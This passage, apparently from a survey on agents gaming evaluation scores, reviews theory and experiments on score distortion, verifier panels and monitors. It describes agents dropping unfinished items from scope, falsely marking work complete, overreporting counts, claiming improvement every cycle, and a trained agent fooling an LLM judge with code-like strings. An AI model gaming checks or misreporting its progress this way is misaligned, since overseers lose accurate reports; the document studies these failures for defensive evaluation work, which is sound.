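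Suppose a coding task has two equally important dimensions, correctness and maintainability, and the score covers only correctness. Let quality in each dimension be the square root of effort, both true weights and r be 1, and λ be 0.5. The effective weights are then 1 and 0.5. Effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight, so the agent spends 80% of its effort on correctness and 20% on maintainability. The evaluator would prefer an equal split, and total quality is about 5% below its maximum. If λ is 0.9, maintainability gets only 1% of the effort and total quality is about 23% below its maximum.

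To predict where distortion will occur, Wang and Huang define a distortion index, Dᵢ, as the effective weight divided by the true weight. They claim that a covered dimension gets too much effort when D is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. The example contradicts this. If r falls to 0.8, D for correctness is 0.9, yet correctness still gets 76% of the effort instead of 50%. The correct threshold follows from their own equations. Write μ* for the value to the agent of one more unit of effort, and μᶠᴮ for the corresponding value under the evaluator's preferred allocation. A dimension gets too much effort when

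Dᵢ > μ*/μᶠᴮ,

which is about 0.73 here. The threshold falls below 1 because neglecting maintainability frees up effort that has to go somewhere. An evaluator who used the published cut-off would expect too little work on correctness and might raise its weight, which would make the neglect of maintainability worse.

Wang and Huang's theorem depends on an assumption that isn't among their axioms, which they intend to be undeniable. Their formula for effective weights assumes that the score covers some dimensions of quality separately and gives the rest no weight. The second axiom requires only that the evaluation have fewer dimensions than quality does. If quality consists of correctness and maintainability, a single number that adds the two with the right weights meets this requirement, yet an agent that maximises it would split its effort equally, with no distortion. The theorem therefore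 applies to scores that omit some dimension of quality, as S and most practical scores do, and doesn't show that every finite evaluation leads to gaming.

This gap also weakens their result about tools. Wang and Huang assume that an agent with T tools has at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

dimensions of quality, because some fraction α of the pairs of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T², the share of dimensions covered must approach zero. With α = 1 and an evaluation that covers three dimensions per tool, coverage is 30 out of 55 dimensions for ten tools and 300 out of 5,050 for a hundred, a fall from 55% to 6%.

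The counting is sound if each dimension needs its own check and α stays constant, but neither condition is certain. Many pairs of tools in a large toolset may never be used together, and a single test of the finished program can fail because of any of hundreds of interactions. Wang and Huang reply that one overall score controls only one direction in the space of qualities, but that is enough if it is the direction the evaluator cares about.

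They also conclude that distortion grows as coverage falls, but this doesn't follow even within their model. In the square-root example with equal weights and λ = 0.5, the loss falls from 4.8% of the maximum with ten tools to 2.4% with a hundred. When a score covers very little, it has little to draw effort towards, so the agent divides most of its effort as the evaluator would wish. With λ = 0.9, the loss rises from 20% to 41%. More tools can therefore reduce or worsen gaming, depending on how strongly the score drives the agent. Wang and Huang suggest testing this by giving one model toolsets of different sizes and measuring quality on the uncovered dimensions, but don't report such an experiment.

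### Weights that make gaming unprofitable

The multitask model takes the weights as given. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, asks which weights would remove the incentive to game a score. The paper is about a reputation system for scientists, but the algebra works for any score that combines several signals.

Suppose that one unit of gaming action i changes signal j by Cᵢⱼ and costs the agent cᵢ, in the same units as the score. The weights w are non-negative and sum to 1. Prost calls them admissible if every gaming action satisfies

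w₁Cᵢ₁ + w₂Cᵢ₂ + … + wₙCᵢₙ ≤ cᵢ.

If a score is a weighted sum with admissible weights, no gaming action raises it by more than the action costs. With any other weights, at least one gaming action does, and doing more of it increases the agent's gain.

S fits this scheme once R and V are replaced with 1 − R and 1 − V, so that higher values of every signal are better. This adds a constant 0.5 to S and changes nothing else. The gaming action is to rush, which turns the careful run into the hasty one.

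| Signal | Careful run | Hasty run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.20 |
| 1 − R | 0.70 | 1.00 | +0.30 |
| 1 − V | 1.00 | 0.67 | −0.33 |

If rushing costs the agent nothing, its net gain under the original weights is the hasty run's lead of 0.06, so those weights aren't admissible. With weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the net gain is

0.4(0.2) + 0.1(0.3) − 0.5(1/3) = −0.057,

and rushing no longer pays. More generally, the weight on the verifiers must be at least 0.6 times the weight on progress plus 0.9 times the weight on rework. The original weights would need 0.48 on the verifiers and have only 0.3.

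The new weights deter rushing, but they may encourage another way of gaming the score. Suppose the agent can also write comments that sway the verifiers without fixing anything, and that one unit of this lowers V by 0.2, lowers progress by 0.1 and raises rework by 0.1. The verifiers' weight must be at most one third to deter this, but at least 0.375 to deter rushing, even if rework has no weight, so no weights can deter both.

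Prost proves that this happens exactly when some mixture of gaming actions raises every signal by more than the mixture costs. If every signal rises by more than the cost, so does any weighted average of them. The converse follows from a standard theorem about systems of linear inequalities. In the example, a mixture of half a unit of rushing and 0.9 units of persuasive comments costs nothing and raises P by 0.01, 1 − R by 0.06 and 1 − V by 0.013, although neither action alone raises all three.

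Reweighting doesn't help at that point. The evaluator has to make one of the actions take more effort or add a signal that the action lowers, such as a check that ignores comments. Similarly, if the agent can mark items complete without effort and without affecting any other signal, the only admissible weight on progress, P, is zero.

Prost's main theorem concerns a score equal to the lowest signal. If admissible weights exist, an agent's gain from gaming this score is at most the difference between its highest and lowest signals when it behaves honestly. The evaluator doesn't need to know the weights. The careful run's signals range from 0.7 to 1, so the limit is 0.3. Rushing about halfway raises the minimum from 0.7 to 0.84, a gain of 0.14 that is within the limit, while rushing all the way lowers it to 0.67. In Prost's simulations on synthetic data, scoring by the minimum lowered the ranks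 of fake identities and colluding accounts, but it also made honest accounts' ranks reflect their quality less accurately.

All these results assume that effects add up in proportion to how much the agent games, which can't stay true as gaming increases if the signals are bounded. They also cover only actions the evaluator has listed, and each new exploit adds a condition that could rule out previously admissible weights. An evaluator who is unsure of an effect can use its highest plausible value, because weights that pass at that value also pass at any lower one.

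### How much independent checks help

If a verifier detects a false claim with probability s, the claim gets past it with probability 1 − s. If K verifiers make independent mistakes, the claim gets past all of them with probability

(1 − s)ᴷ.

With s = 0.5 and K = 3, this expression equals 0.125, so three rather poor verifiers catch 87.5% of false claims. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) presents the expression as an upper limit on the gaming rate, which Su defines as the share of an agent's claimed successes that are false.

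The proof establishes only the chance that a false claim survives, which doesn't determine how many false claims the agent makes. If 90 of 100 claims are false, the gaming rate is 90%, however many the verifiers catch. The rate falls only if detection discourages the agent from making false claims. Su assumes that the penalty at least cancels the gain. But if it only cancels the gain, then with three such verifiers a false claim still benefits the agent one time in eight and leaves it no worse off the rest of the time. To deter an agent that weighs gains against losses, being caught must leave it worse off by at least one seventh of what it gains when a false claim survives.

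The formula also requires the verifiers to be independent. Without independence, three verifiers that each catch half of all false claims could together miss anything from none of them, if each claim is caught by at least one verifier, to half of them, if all three miss the same claims. Panels of language models tend to share some of their mistakes, so the formula usually overestimates how many false claims they catch.

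The result fails under averaging even when the verifiers are independent, because one rejection is no longer enough to cancel the gain from a false claim. Suppose an agent gains 0.16 by cutting a corner, as in the worked example, and three independent verifiers each have a 50% chance of rejecting the work. Under S, one rejection lowers the score by 0.10 and two lower it by 0.20, so the agent still gains if at most one verifier rejects. The chance of that is one in two, compared with one in eight if a single rejection were enough to cancel the gain.

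Adding verifiers doesn't help, because the expected value of V is 0.5 for a panel of any size. The expected penalty is therefore always 0.15, which is less than the gain from cutting corners. A larger panel only makes the penalty more predictable. The gain exceeds the penalty in 62% of runs with ten verifiers and in about 76% with a hundred. If any single rejection cancelled the gain, corner-cutting would raise the score in fewer than 0.1% of runs with ten verifiers. Su's theorem doesn't account for the good work that such a strict rule would wrongly reject.

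### Paying for net progress

Task progress has a different weakness during training, when developers often reward an agent as it works. If each completed item earns 0.1, the agent can complete an item, reopen it and complete it again, earning 0.2 for one item's work.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a form of reward that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. The developer assigns each state a number Φ, the potential, such as the share of items complete. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

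γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Without discounting (γ = 1), the agent loses 0.1 when it reopens the item, and the three moves earn 0.1 in total. Over a whole run, all the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the final potential minus the initial one. If the developer also sets the potential to zero at the end of every run, the total depends only on where the agent started. It is then the same for every policy, so the extra reward can guide learning without changing which policy is best.

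S already counts P only once, at the end of a run, so reopening items can't inflate S. But shaping can't detect false progress, because an agent that marks items complete without doing them raises the potential as much as one that does the work.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, use the same cancellation with a measure that is harder to fake. They reward a learning system for reducing its prediction error on a fixed set of audit data that it can't choose, inspect or alter. The reward is negative when the error rises, so the total reward equals the error at the start minus the error at the end, however long training lasts.

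A real audit set is only a sample, so its error can differ from the true error. Let Δ be the largest such difference for any model the system could become. Mittal and Gupta show that

total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ.

The intermediate measurements cancel, so only errors in the first and last can create false progress. Each error is at most Δ, which limits false progress to 2Δ however many steps the system takes. Suppose errors lie between 0 and 1, the system could become any of 1,000 models, and the audit set contains 2,000 independent examples. The standard formula then gives a limit of about 0.10, with 95% confidence. Halving that limit would take four times as many examples.

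The guarantee fails if developers drop the negative rewards, because the system can then forget and relearn the same thing and be rewarded each time. In Mittal and Gupta's experiments on grid puzzles, it also failed when they scored progress on the system's own training data, which overstated true progress by a factor of about 40. Reusing one audit set let an attacker that saw only the audit scores gain 3.24 in false progress, about twice the calculated limit of 1.64. Using fresh subsets of the data or rounding the published scores kept the attacker's gain below the limit.

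The equivalent for a coding agent would be a reward for changes in its pass rate on hidden tests, counting losses as well as gains. If the agent could learn the hidden tests from its scores, Δ would be too large for the limit to be useful. Even a perfect limit would apply only to what the tests measure. If the tests don't detect a security hole, the agent can make real progress on them and leave the hole open.

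### When strong selection does harm

The remaining theorems concern selection, in which a developer generates many candidates and keeps those with the highest scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as the goal plus an error. They show that as the developer keeps a smaller fraction of candidates, the effect on the goal depends on how quickly large errors become rare (the tail of the error's distribution).

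When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that a very high score is still evidence of good work. When they follow a power law, errors many times the usual size are common enough that the highest scores come mostly from error. If the goal's true value can't exceed 1, a score far above 1 must be mostly error.

Heavy tails can also make the best-scoring candidates worse than those just below them. Under a power law, an error that exceeds a threshold does so, on average, by an amount proportional to the threshold. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to reach the cut-off, so if it gets there, it tends to overshoot by more and score higher.

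The table gives the main results, including two in which the error depends on the goal.

| Goal | Error | Average goal as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of the goal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |
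| Exponential | Power law, larger when the goal is low | Approaches its minimum |
| Unbounded below | Heaviest tail when the goal is worst | Falls without limit |

In the exponential case, further selection only wastes effort. In the third row, it gives worse results than milder selection, though no worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even with a correlation of 0.99 between the measure and the goal, keeping fewer than about 14% of candidates can already be counterproductive. Keeping the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

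The fourth row comes from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), which drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. In their example, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, the reverse of what the independent cases suggest. They also show that with normal distributions the goal keeps rising even if the error depends on it, provided that the goal varies more than the error. Without that condition, the average goal can fall as selection becomes stricter, even with normal errors. Their formula implies that this happens, for example, when the error has four times the goal's variance and a correlation of −0.75 with it.

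This kind of dependence is likely when agents cut corners, because the runs with the most inflated scores often contain the least real work. The limits in these theorems don't apply literally to S, which can't exceed 0.50, but a bounded score can fail in a similar way. If a rare exploit scores even slightly higher than honest runs can, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of enough runs will almost always keep one that used the exploit, as in the earlier example of an exploit with a 1% chance per run.

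## Controlled tasks: how each signal is gamed

Even when a theorem proves that a score can be gamed, it takes experiments to find out whether agents game it. In a controlled task, the researcher knows the true outcome and can compare it with the score after every run. Agents in such experiments have inflated measures of task progress and gotten incorrect work past verifiers. The evidence that agents game rework signals is only indirect, so the mechanisms described for rework are hypotheses.

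### Task progress when the agent chooses the scope

In Kezendirane's order-processing task, introduced earlier for its replay test, the agent controls both the numerator and the denominator of its progress score. Each scenario has four orders that the agent must reconcile with delivery records and two that aren't part of the task. For each required order, the agent must record an outcome and a delivered quantity and cite the right evidence. It has ten tools, no shell or file access, and a limit of 30 actions. Its visible score is the share of in-scope orders that it has marked complete. A hidden verifier accepts a run only if the agent submitted a report, kept every required order in scope and recorded each one correctly, regardless of which orders it marked complete.

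Suppose the agent has correctly reconciled two of the four orders and marked them complete, for a score of 0.5. It can raise the score in three ways without doing any more work on the required orders.

| Move | New score | Repair that restores 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion: drop the two unfinished orders | 2/2 = 1.00 | Put them back in scope |
| Unsupported completion: mark the two unfinished orders complete | 4/4 = 1.00 | Clear the two marks |
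| Scope padding: add the two outside orders and finish them | 4/6 = 0.67 | Remove the outside orders |

When an agent pads, it does real work but on the wrong orders. This raises the average the way extra verifier calls do when they are bound to pass.

When replaying a run, Kezendirane also checks the state just before each action. Dropping a required order counts as an attempt to game the score only if the agent hasn't yet resolved that order. Marking an order complete counts only if no entry cites existing evidence that belongs to that order. An attempt counts as successful if repairing that one move lowers the score.

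Repairing one move at a time can miss successful gaming when an agent combines two moves. Suppose an agent finishes three of four orders, falsely marks the fourth complete and then drops it from the scope. Its score is 3/3. Restoring only the fourth order gives 4/4, because the false mark is still there, and clearing only the mark gives 3/3, because the order is still out of scope. Neither repair lowers the score, so the procedure records at most an unsuccessful attempt, although undoing both moves would give 3/4. Kezendirane also computes the score with the moves undone together, but uses it only to measure how much the score was inflated. An evaluator who adopts the method should also use that joint score to classify runs.

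Of Llama 3.1 8B's 60 runs, 14 used one of the first two shortcuts and 35 were honest failures. In 29 of the honest failures, the score was above true progress. An evaluator who treated every inflated score as gaming would have wrongly flagged those 29 runs, more than twice the number of successful exploits.

A second experiment used a smaller agent, Llama 3.2 3B, on an easier version of the task with three required orders and worked examples. Of 288 submitted runs, four attempted one of the two main shortcuts and nine tried padding, with one success in each group. In 160 of the 162 honest failures, the score was below true progress, usually because the agent had done correct work but had not marked it complete. With the larger agent, the same signal had mostly overstated progress.

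The rate of attempts at the main shortcuts fell from 23% to about 1% between the two experiments, but the agent and the task both changed, so we can't tell which caused the drop. Small, constructed tasks can show that an agent is able to use a shortcut, but the designer decides which shortcuts exist and how easy they are to find. Kezendirane made two of the tools permissive on purpose. Neither percentage estimates how often an agent in commercial use would take such shortcuts. Constructed tasks also need a target that software can check exactly, so they can't test qualities such as maintainability, which practical scores are most likely to miss.

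Kezendirane also tested whether language models could spot the gaming from a log of each run. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught nine of the 14 attempts and wrongly flagged one of the 35 honest failures. A simple program with two fixed rules caught all 14, also with one false alarm, but it had an advantage because it used the same conditions that define an attempt.

Neither detected padding, which no rule or prompt mentioned. Gemini flagged none of 25 scripted padding runs, even when its prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. Most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders but did not connect them to the score. Llama 3.1 8B, used as a monitor on the same logs, flagged all 25 runs, but every explanation wrongly claimed that the agent had removed required orders. Because all 25 runs followed one script, the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar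 exploits in general, but they are a reason to test monitors on shortcuts that their instructions don't mention.

### Reported and verified counts

An agent can also overstate its progress in its own report. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, study tasks that specify a number, such as finding 50 relevant files. They call the ability to continue until the work is really done "quantitative goal persistence". A run is complete when a verifier has accepted at least N distinct items. Progress inflation occurs when the agent reports more items than the verifier has accepted, and its size is

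|reported count − verified count| / N.

If the agent reports 50 items and the verifier has accepted 40, the error is 0.2. Cai and colleagues distinguish this overreporting from stopping early without claiming to have finished, which doesn't mislead anyone.

False claims of completion were rare where Cai and colleagues tabulated them. In one set of tasks, agents had to make small edits or answer questions about data, and a checker had to accept each edit or answer. Cai and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model and supporting software, with 24 runs each. In 22 combinations, no run ended with a false claim, and in the other two the rate was 16.7%. Far more runs stopped early or used up their budget. The results don't show how much agents exaggerate when they do, because Cai and colleagues don't report the size of the error in reported counts.

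Repetition was a bigger problem. In a separate set of 36 tasks, agents searched three Python code repositories for between 10 and 100 items. With GPT-4.1-mini and standard control software, the average run ended with only 6.4 valid items, and 88% of submissions were duplicates. Since only 12 in every 100 submissions were new, a progress signal that counted submissions would be about eight times too high. The agents had probably just lost track of what they had submitted, but a score based on that count would still have risen with each duplicate.

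Blocking false claims does little to prevent lost work. Refusing to let GPT-4.1 finish until the verifier confirmed that it had reached the target raised its success rate by 8.3 percentage points on one of the two software frameworks, with a 95% interval that included zero. Software that also remembered submitted items and search pages raised it by 41.7 points. More capable coding agents had trouble with large targets too. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, both since superseded, each reached the target in seven of nine tasks with 50 items and three of nine with 100. Adding a checklist to the prompt didn't change those numbers.

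### Loops that mistake stagnation for progress

When an agent works in a loop and judges for itself whether each change was an improvement, the progress signal may contain no outside information. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, measured this by asking an agent to increase sign-ups on a small website. A simulator on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach calculated sign-ups from four properties of the site: page size, text length, number of sign-up steps and whether there was a clear sign-up button.

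Park and Choi compared three evaluators, with three runs each. In each run, the agent proposed six changes, and the evaluator decided whether to keep each one or roll it back. The first evaluator accepted the agent's own report. The second was a stronger language model that read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. The third kept a change only if the simulator showed more sign-ups. The site started at an average of 33.3.

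| Evaluator | Changes accepted | Accepted changes that didn't help | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 18 of 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 9 of 18 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 8 of 18 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The 0% is true by construction. The agent's claims carried no information because it claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles of the main experiment, even though 56% of the changes left sign-ups the same or lower. In one run that relied on the agent's report, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 over three changes as the agent removed unnecessary steps and added a clear button. The next three changes, which included adding a customer testimonial, reduced sign-ups to 91, but the loop recorded all six changes as improvements.

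The stronger model accepted 40% of the changes that didn't help and rejected three of the eight that did. On a second task, where success meant meeting five listed requirements that were visible in the files, it judged every change correctly. The agent's own report was no more reliable on this task than on the first, and half the changes accepted because of it achieved nothing. A more capable judge can therefore help if the evidence is in what it reads, but it can't learn how visitors will respond to a web page by reading the page more carefully.

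Park and Choi chose the simulator weights that determined how often plausible changes did harm, so the 56% doesn't carry over to real websites. They also broadened their definition of false progress to include harmful changes. Their draft plan counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and by that measure every evaluator scored zero, because the unhelpful changes the evaluators accepted all reduced sign-ups. The broader definition is sensible, but the headline result depends on it. The simulator was also an imperfect proxy. It counted removing email verification as an improvement, while the stronger model's assessment was that this would only add unverified accounts.

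Park and Choi built the experiment after observing something similar in a consumer web service, where an agent loop ran for about six weeks and 61 cycles. The loop judged each cycle by whether it had produced a new way of analysing the problem, and it accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. Over the same period, visits, sign-ups, payments and search indexing were flat or zero. The loop recorded this stagnation but counted doing so as new analysis.

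After the operators moved the judgment to a separate process that checked real outcomes, the next cycles shifted from analysis to releasing changes. Park and Choi offer the case only as motivation, since it is a single deployment with no comparison. The operators also changed the judge and the success criterion at the same time, and the old criterion might have accepted all 57 cycles no matter which judge applied it.

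### Rework: three ways to lower the rate

Suppose an evaluator measures rework, R, as the share of an agent's lines of code that revise its own earlier lines. A careful agent writes 70 lines, finds a fault and writes 30 more to fix it, so R is 0.3. The agent could reduce R to zero in several ways.

The agent could leave the fault alone, or it could put the 30 corrected lines in a new file and redirect the program to them, leaving the old code unused. If the evaluator's software looks for revisions within each file, it counts those lines as new work. The agent could also make the edit when the evaluator isn't counting, for example by keeping drafts out of the recorded history or leaving the fix to a later run. Handing the repair to another agent has the same effect, because the second agent isn't revising its own work.

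Each of these raises S by 0.06, but their effects on the code differ. Leaving the fault alone makes the code worse. Replacing the code removes the fault but leaves dead code for somebody to maintain. Keeping drafts out of the record doesn't change the code. R would also fall to zero if the agent planned better and made no mistake, which is what the evaluator hoped to encourage, so R can't be used to distinguish among these cases.

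These possibilities follow from the definition of rework, but it is a hypothesis that agents would adopt them under a score like S. To test it directly, researchers could plant the same faults in two groups of runs, penalize rework in only one group, and count how many faults the agents repaired in each. Repository records can show how often people later revert an agent's changes, but not whether a penalty discouraged the agent from fixing those changes itself.

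Park and Choi's results suggest that a penalty for rework could do harm, because the best runs kept their gains by undoing bad changes. If P were the share of changes that the loop accepted and R the share that it rolled back, with V left out, the runs that relied on the agent's report would score 0.50, those with the stronger model 0.15 and those with the simulator 0.11. This is the reverse of their order by final sign-ups. These scores are only a calculation from the published averages, and the evaluator rolled the changes back, not the agent. Park and Choi had three runs for each evaluator and don't claim that the order is stable.

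Cai and colleagues measured repeated work, which is related to rework but includes repetition that revises nothing. On the editing and data tasks, GPT-5.4 with standard control software had a duplicate rate of zero because it never got an item accepted. With GPT-4.1 on one framework, software that tracked the remaining items increased the duplicate rate from 0.48 to 0.57 but also raised accepted items from 0.9 to 7.3 per run. On the repository searches, filtering out duplicates removed all the repetition but didn't raise the success rate beyond what blocking premature stops had achieved. A lower duplicate rate therefore didn't reliably mean that more work got done.

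### Answers that mislead a verifier

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of an agent learning to avoid rejection. In this benchmark, agents use simulated phone apps such as email, chat and a calendar. A verifier compares every action that changes something with a reference solution written by a person. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent replied to, and uses a language model to judge free text. Agents can look things up any number of times without affecting the result.

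Search tasks ask a question such as which city most of the user's friends live in. The verifier checks only the message containing the answer, so the result depends on one judgment by a language model. When Froger and colleagues used the verifier as a reward for training, the agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex strings that resembled computer code. They give an example that the judge accepted even though it contains no meaningful answer. Such a message would reduce V from 1 to 0 and raise S by 0.30.

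In later experiments, adding a check on the message's style that didn't refer to the task stopped the exploit. Froger and colleagues don't say which model they trained or how often it used the exploit, so the case shows only that a model can find such a weakness during training.

Ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss a weakness like this. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of those the Gaia2 verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language model that judged whole runs by itself. But those runs came from agents that hadn't trained against the verifier. An input that almost never occurs in ordinary runs has almost no effect on measured accuracy, even if it reliably fools the judge. Training can make such an input common.

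### When the agent chooses what the verifier checks

Some verifiers check the agent's own statements, which gives the agent another way to avoid rejection. In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) studied an agent that designs prediction models and explains its choices. Their verifier tests each claim in the explanation by contradicting it. If the agent says that a customer's income is an important input, the verifier removes income, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy falls. The explanation's score is the average fall in accuracy across all claims, with any increase counted as zero.

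If k of n claims matter and contradicting each of those costs d in accuracy on average, the score is

(k/n) × d.

Suppose the agent makes eight claims. Contradicting any one of the first four makes a difference of 0.04, while contradicting any of the other four, the inert claims, makes no difference. The score is 0.020. If the agent deletes one inert claim, the score rises to 0.023, and if it deletes all four, the score rises to 0.040, even though the prediction model hasn't changed.

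Deleting an inert claim can improve an explanation, since the claim was probably wrong, but the average also rewards deleting true claims. An explanation with two true claims that score 0.06 and 0.02 averages 0.04, and dropping the weaker one raises the average to 0.06. An agent gets the highest score by stating only its strongest claim.

Lee and colleagues call this claim minimisation and list it among four ways a verifier can fail:

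- Silence: the verifier produces no usable measurement, for instance because every change in accuracy is too small to distinguish from noise.
- Lack of testing: the verifier has so little influence on the agent's choices that the agent has no reason to game it.
- Claim minimisation: the agent raises its average by saying less.
- Oracle exploitation: the agent consults the verifier before committing itself and keeps the claims that pass.

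A lack of testing is easy to mistake for robustness. To detect it, Lee and colleagues define a pressure ratio,

ρ = average of (λ × verifier score) / standard deviation of accuracy,

where λ is the weight on the verifier and both quantities cover all the designs that the agent tried in a run. If the verifier adds an average of 0.002 to the objective and accuracy varies by 0.04, ρ is 0.05, and differences in accuracy will usually decide which design wins. In their own original system, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.089 across six datasets. Part of the reason was a rule that reduced λ when accuracy was low, so the verifier had much less influence than its nominal weight implied. The absence of gaming in that system would have shown nothing about the verifier.

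They then removed the rule and increased the weight in steps, with three runs per setting on each dataset. At the highest weight, ρ reached 41.7 on one dataset and 63.7 on another. The agent still didn't make fewer claims. Using a different search method or about twice as many attempts didn't change this. Each search had 15 runs per dataset, too few for the tests to detect anything but a large trend.

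The agent could make fewer claims. When a prompt explained the averaging rule and told it to state fewer claims without losing accuracy, the number fell by 18% to 35% on four of the six datasets. On one dataset, deleting a single inert claim could have been worth up to about two standard deviations of accuracy at the highest weight, but the search never found this shortcut.

Lee and colleagues attribute this mostly to the design of the experiment. The agent's feedback included the verifier's score but not the number of claims, and each run tried at most 38 designs. The model's parameters didn't change, so nothing carried over from one run to the next. The verifier in use also tested some claims together, so deleting one didn't always raise the score. The prompt supplied both an explanation and an instruction, so it's unclear whether an agent that knew the averaging rule would have exploited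 it unprompted. Training involves far more attempts and changes the parameters, and in Gaia2 training produced an exploit much less obvious than making fewer claims.

The pressure ratio, ρ, can overstate the verifier's influence on the choice between designs because its numerator is the average verifier score. If every design received the same verifier score, ρ could be enormous while accuracy alone decided the winner. The ratio is better suited to claim minimisation, because the gain from deleting a claim is proportional to the level of the score. Lee and colleagues also measure influence on choices more directly, by how often removing the verifier from the objective would change the winning design. It would do so in 28% of runs of the original system, always between designs with equal accuracy, and in 78% when the weight was 5. Some of the choices at that weight lowered accuracy by as much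 as 0.21.

Giving the agent access to the verifier had a more visible effect. In another experiment, the agent could use the verifier in some runs to test up to four features per design before submitting it. On four of the six datasets, the agent made fewer claims in these runs and a larger share of them passed, although most of the differences were within the variation between identical runs. On a credit-scoring dataset, the share that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while the explanation's score on data that the agent hadn't seen fell from 0.034 to 0.016. An evaluator who looked only at the pass rate would have recorded an improvement. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because the verifier capped the scores of designs with few features, and on that dataset the agent produced such designs only when it had access to the verifier.

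## Studies of verifier panels

An agent that can consult a verifier or train against it can learn what the verifier accepts and change its outputs to match. Most studies of verifier panels don't test this, because they collect the outputs first and then compare ways of judging them. They can show whether several verifiers judge better than one, but not how well a panel would judge outputs from an agent that had learned what the panel accepts.

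### How shared errors limit a panel

Suppose K verifiers score the same output. Each score is the true quality plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two verifiers have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the summed errors is Kσ² plus K(K − 1) covariances of rσ² each. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the mean score:

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/K).

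Adding verifiers shrinks only the second term. With r = 0.6, five verifiers reduce the variance of the mean to 68% of a single verifier's, and no panel can reduce it below 60%. The table gives the variance of the mean as a percentage of a single verifier's.

| Correlation | 3 verifiers | 5 verifiers | 10 verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 44% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 68% | 64% |
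| 0.9 | 93% | 92% | 91% |

By the same formula, a panel is equivalent to K/(1 + (K − 1)r) independent verifiers, or about 1.5 for the panel of five. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) cites Kohli's (2026) finding that nine frontier models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent judges. Shu's own panel of seven was equivalent to 2.6.

Majority votes also help less when verifiers make the same errors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *VSTRESS* with five synthetic verdicts per item, each wrong about 35% of the time. With independent errors, a majority vote raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on good items and the accuracy on bad ones) from 0.64 to 0.75. They then made the other four verdicts copy the first on a growing share of items, which left the first verdict's accuracy unchanged. The gain from voting fell from 0.11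 to 0.06 when the verdicts were copies about half the time, and to zero when they always were.

The verifiers agreed more as their errors became more alike. With independent errors, at least four of the five agreed on just under half the items, and the majority was right on 89% of those. With fully shared errors, all five agreed on every item and were right on 66%. An evaluator who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy would be most confident in the panel with fully shared errors, which provides the least information.

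Majority voting also improves accuracy only when verifiers are right more often than wrong. When verdicts were wrong 65% of the time, taking the majority lowered balanced accuracy from 0.36 to 0.24.

In a test with real verifiers, five calls with largely unrelated errors reached 0.80, compared with 0.72 for five calls with a common source of error. The synthetic test is better controlled, because only the dependence between errors changed. Hu and colleagues also tried choosing each verifier by how much its verdict was likely to add to those already collected. With about the same total number of calls, this method judged 1,497 items at a balanced accuracy of 0.654, while calling five verifiers for every item judged 1,024 items at 0.638.

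### The case for equal votes

Lifshitz and colleagues, whose voting panel did well on competition maths, built 20 deliberately different verifiers from two inexpensive models. The verifiers varied in what they checked, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy, and in how they checked it, such as going step by step or rephrasing the solution. For each subject, the researchers kept the subset that worked best on validation questions and gave each verifier in it one vote.

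To test whether the variety mattered, they also ran the single best verifier the same number of times. Across two hard benchmarks and four models that wrote the answers, the varied panel chose better answers in seven of eight comparisons. The margins were small on the benchmark with 300 test questions, from 0.4 to 2.3 points, and erratic on the one with 100. Still, an advantage for the varied panel makes sense, because repeating a verifier averages out its random variation but leaves its blind spots in place.

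Weaker verifiers could also improve a stronger model's accuracy. GPT-4o solved 68.3% of the maths problems with a single answer, and its score rose by eight points when a panel of weaker models chose among several answers. The panel did less well on programming. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, its choices lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94% to 92%. When the much weaker Gemma-2-9B wrote the programs, the panel picked a correct one for 32% of problems, compared with 51% for a trained reward model.

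In one illustration from Lifshitz and colleagues, five verifiers examine an incorrect maths solution. One checks unit conversions, finds no units to convert and approves. Three others find the mistake, so the majority is right, but the approval from a verifier with nothing to check counts as much as a rejection from one that followed the algebra. An evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing verifiers carefully, as these researchers did, although leaving a verifier out gives it a weight of zero. When they let all 20 verifiers vote, accuracy fell slightly in seven of eight comparisons and was unchanged in the other. Their results therefore support equal votes among verifiers that someone has already tested on labelled examples.

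### When one verifier beats the panel

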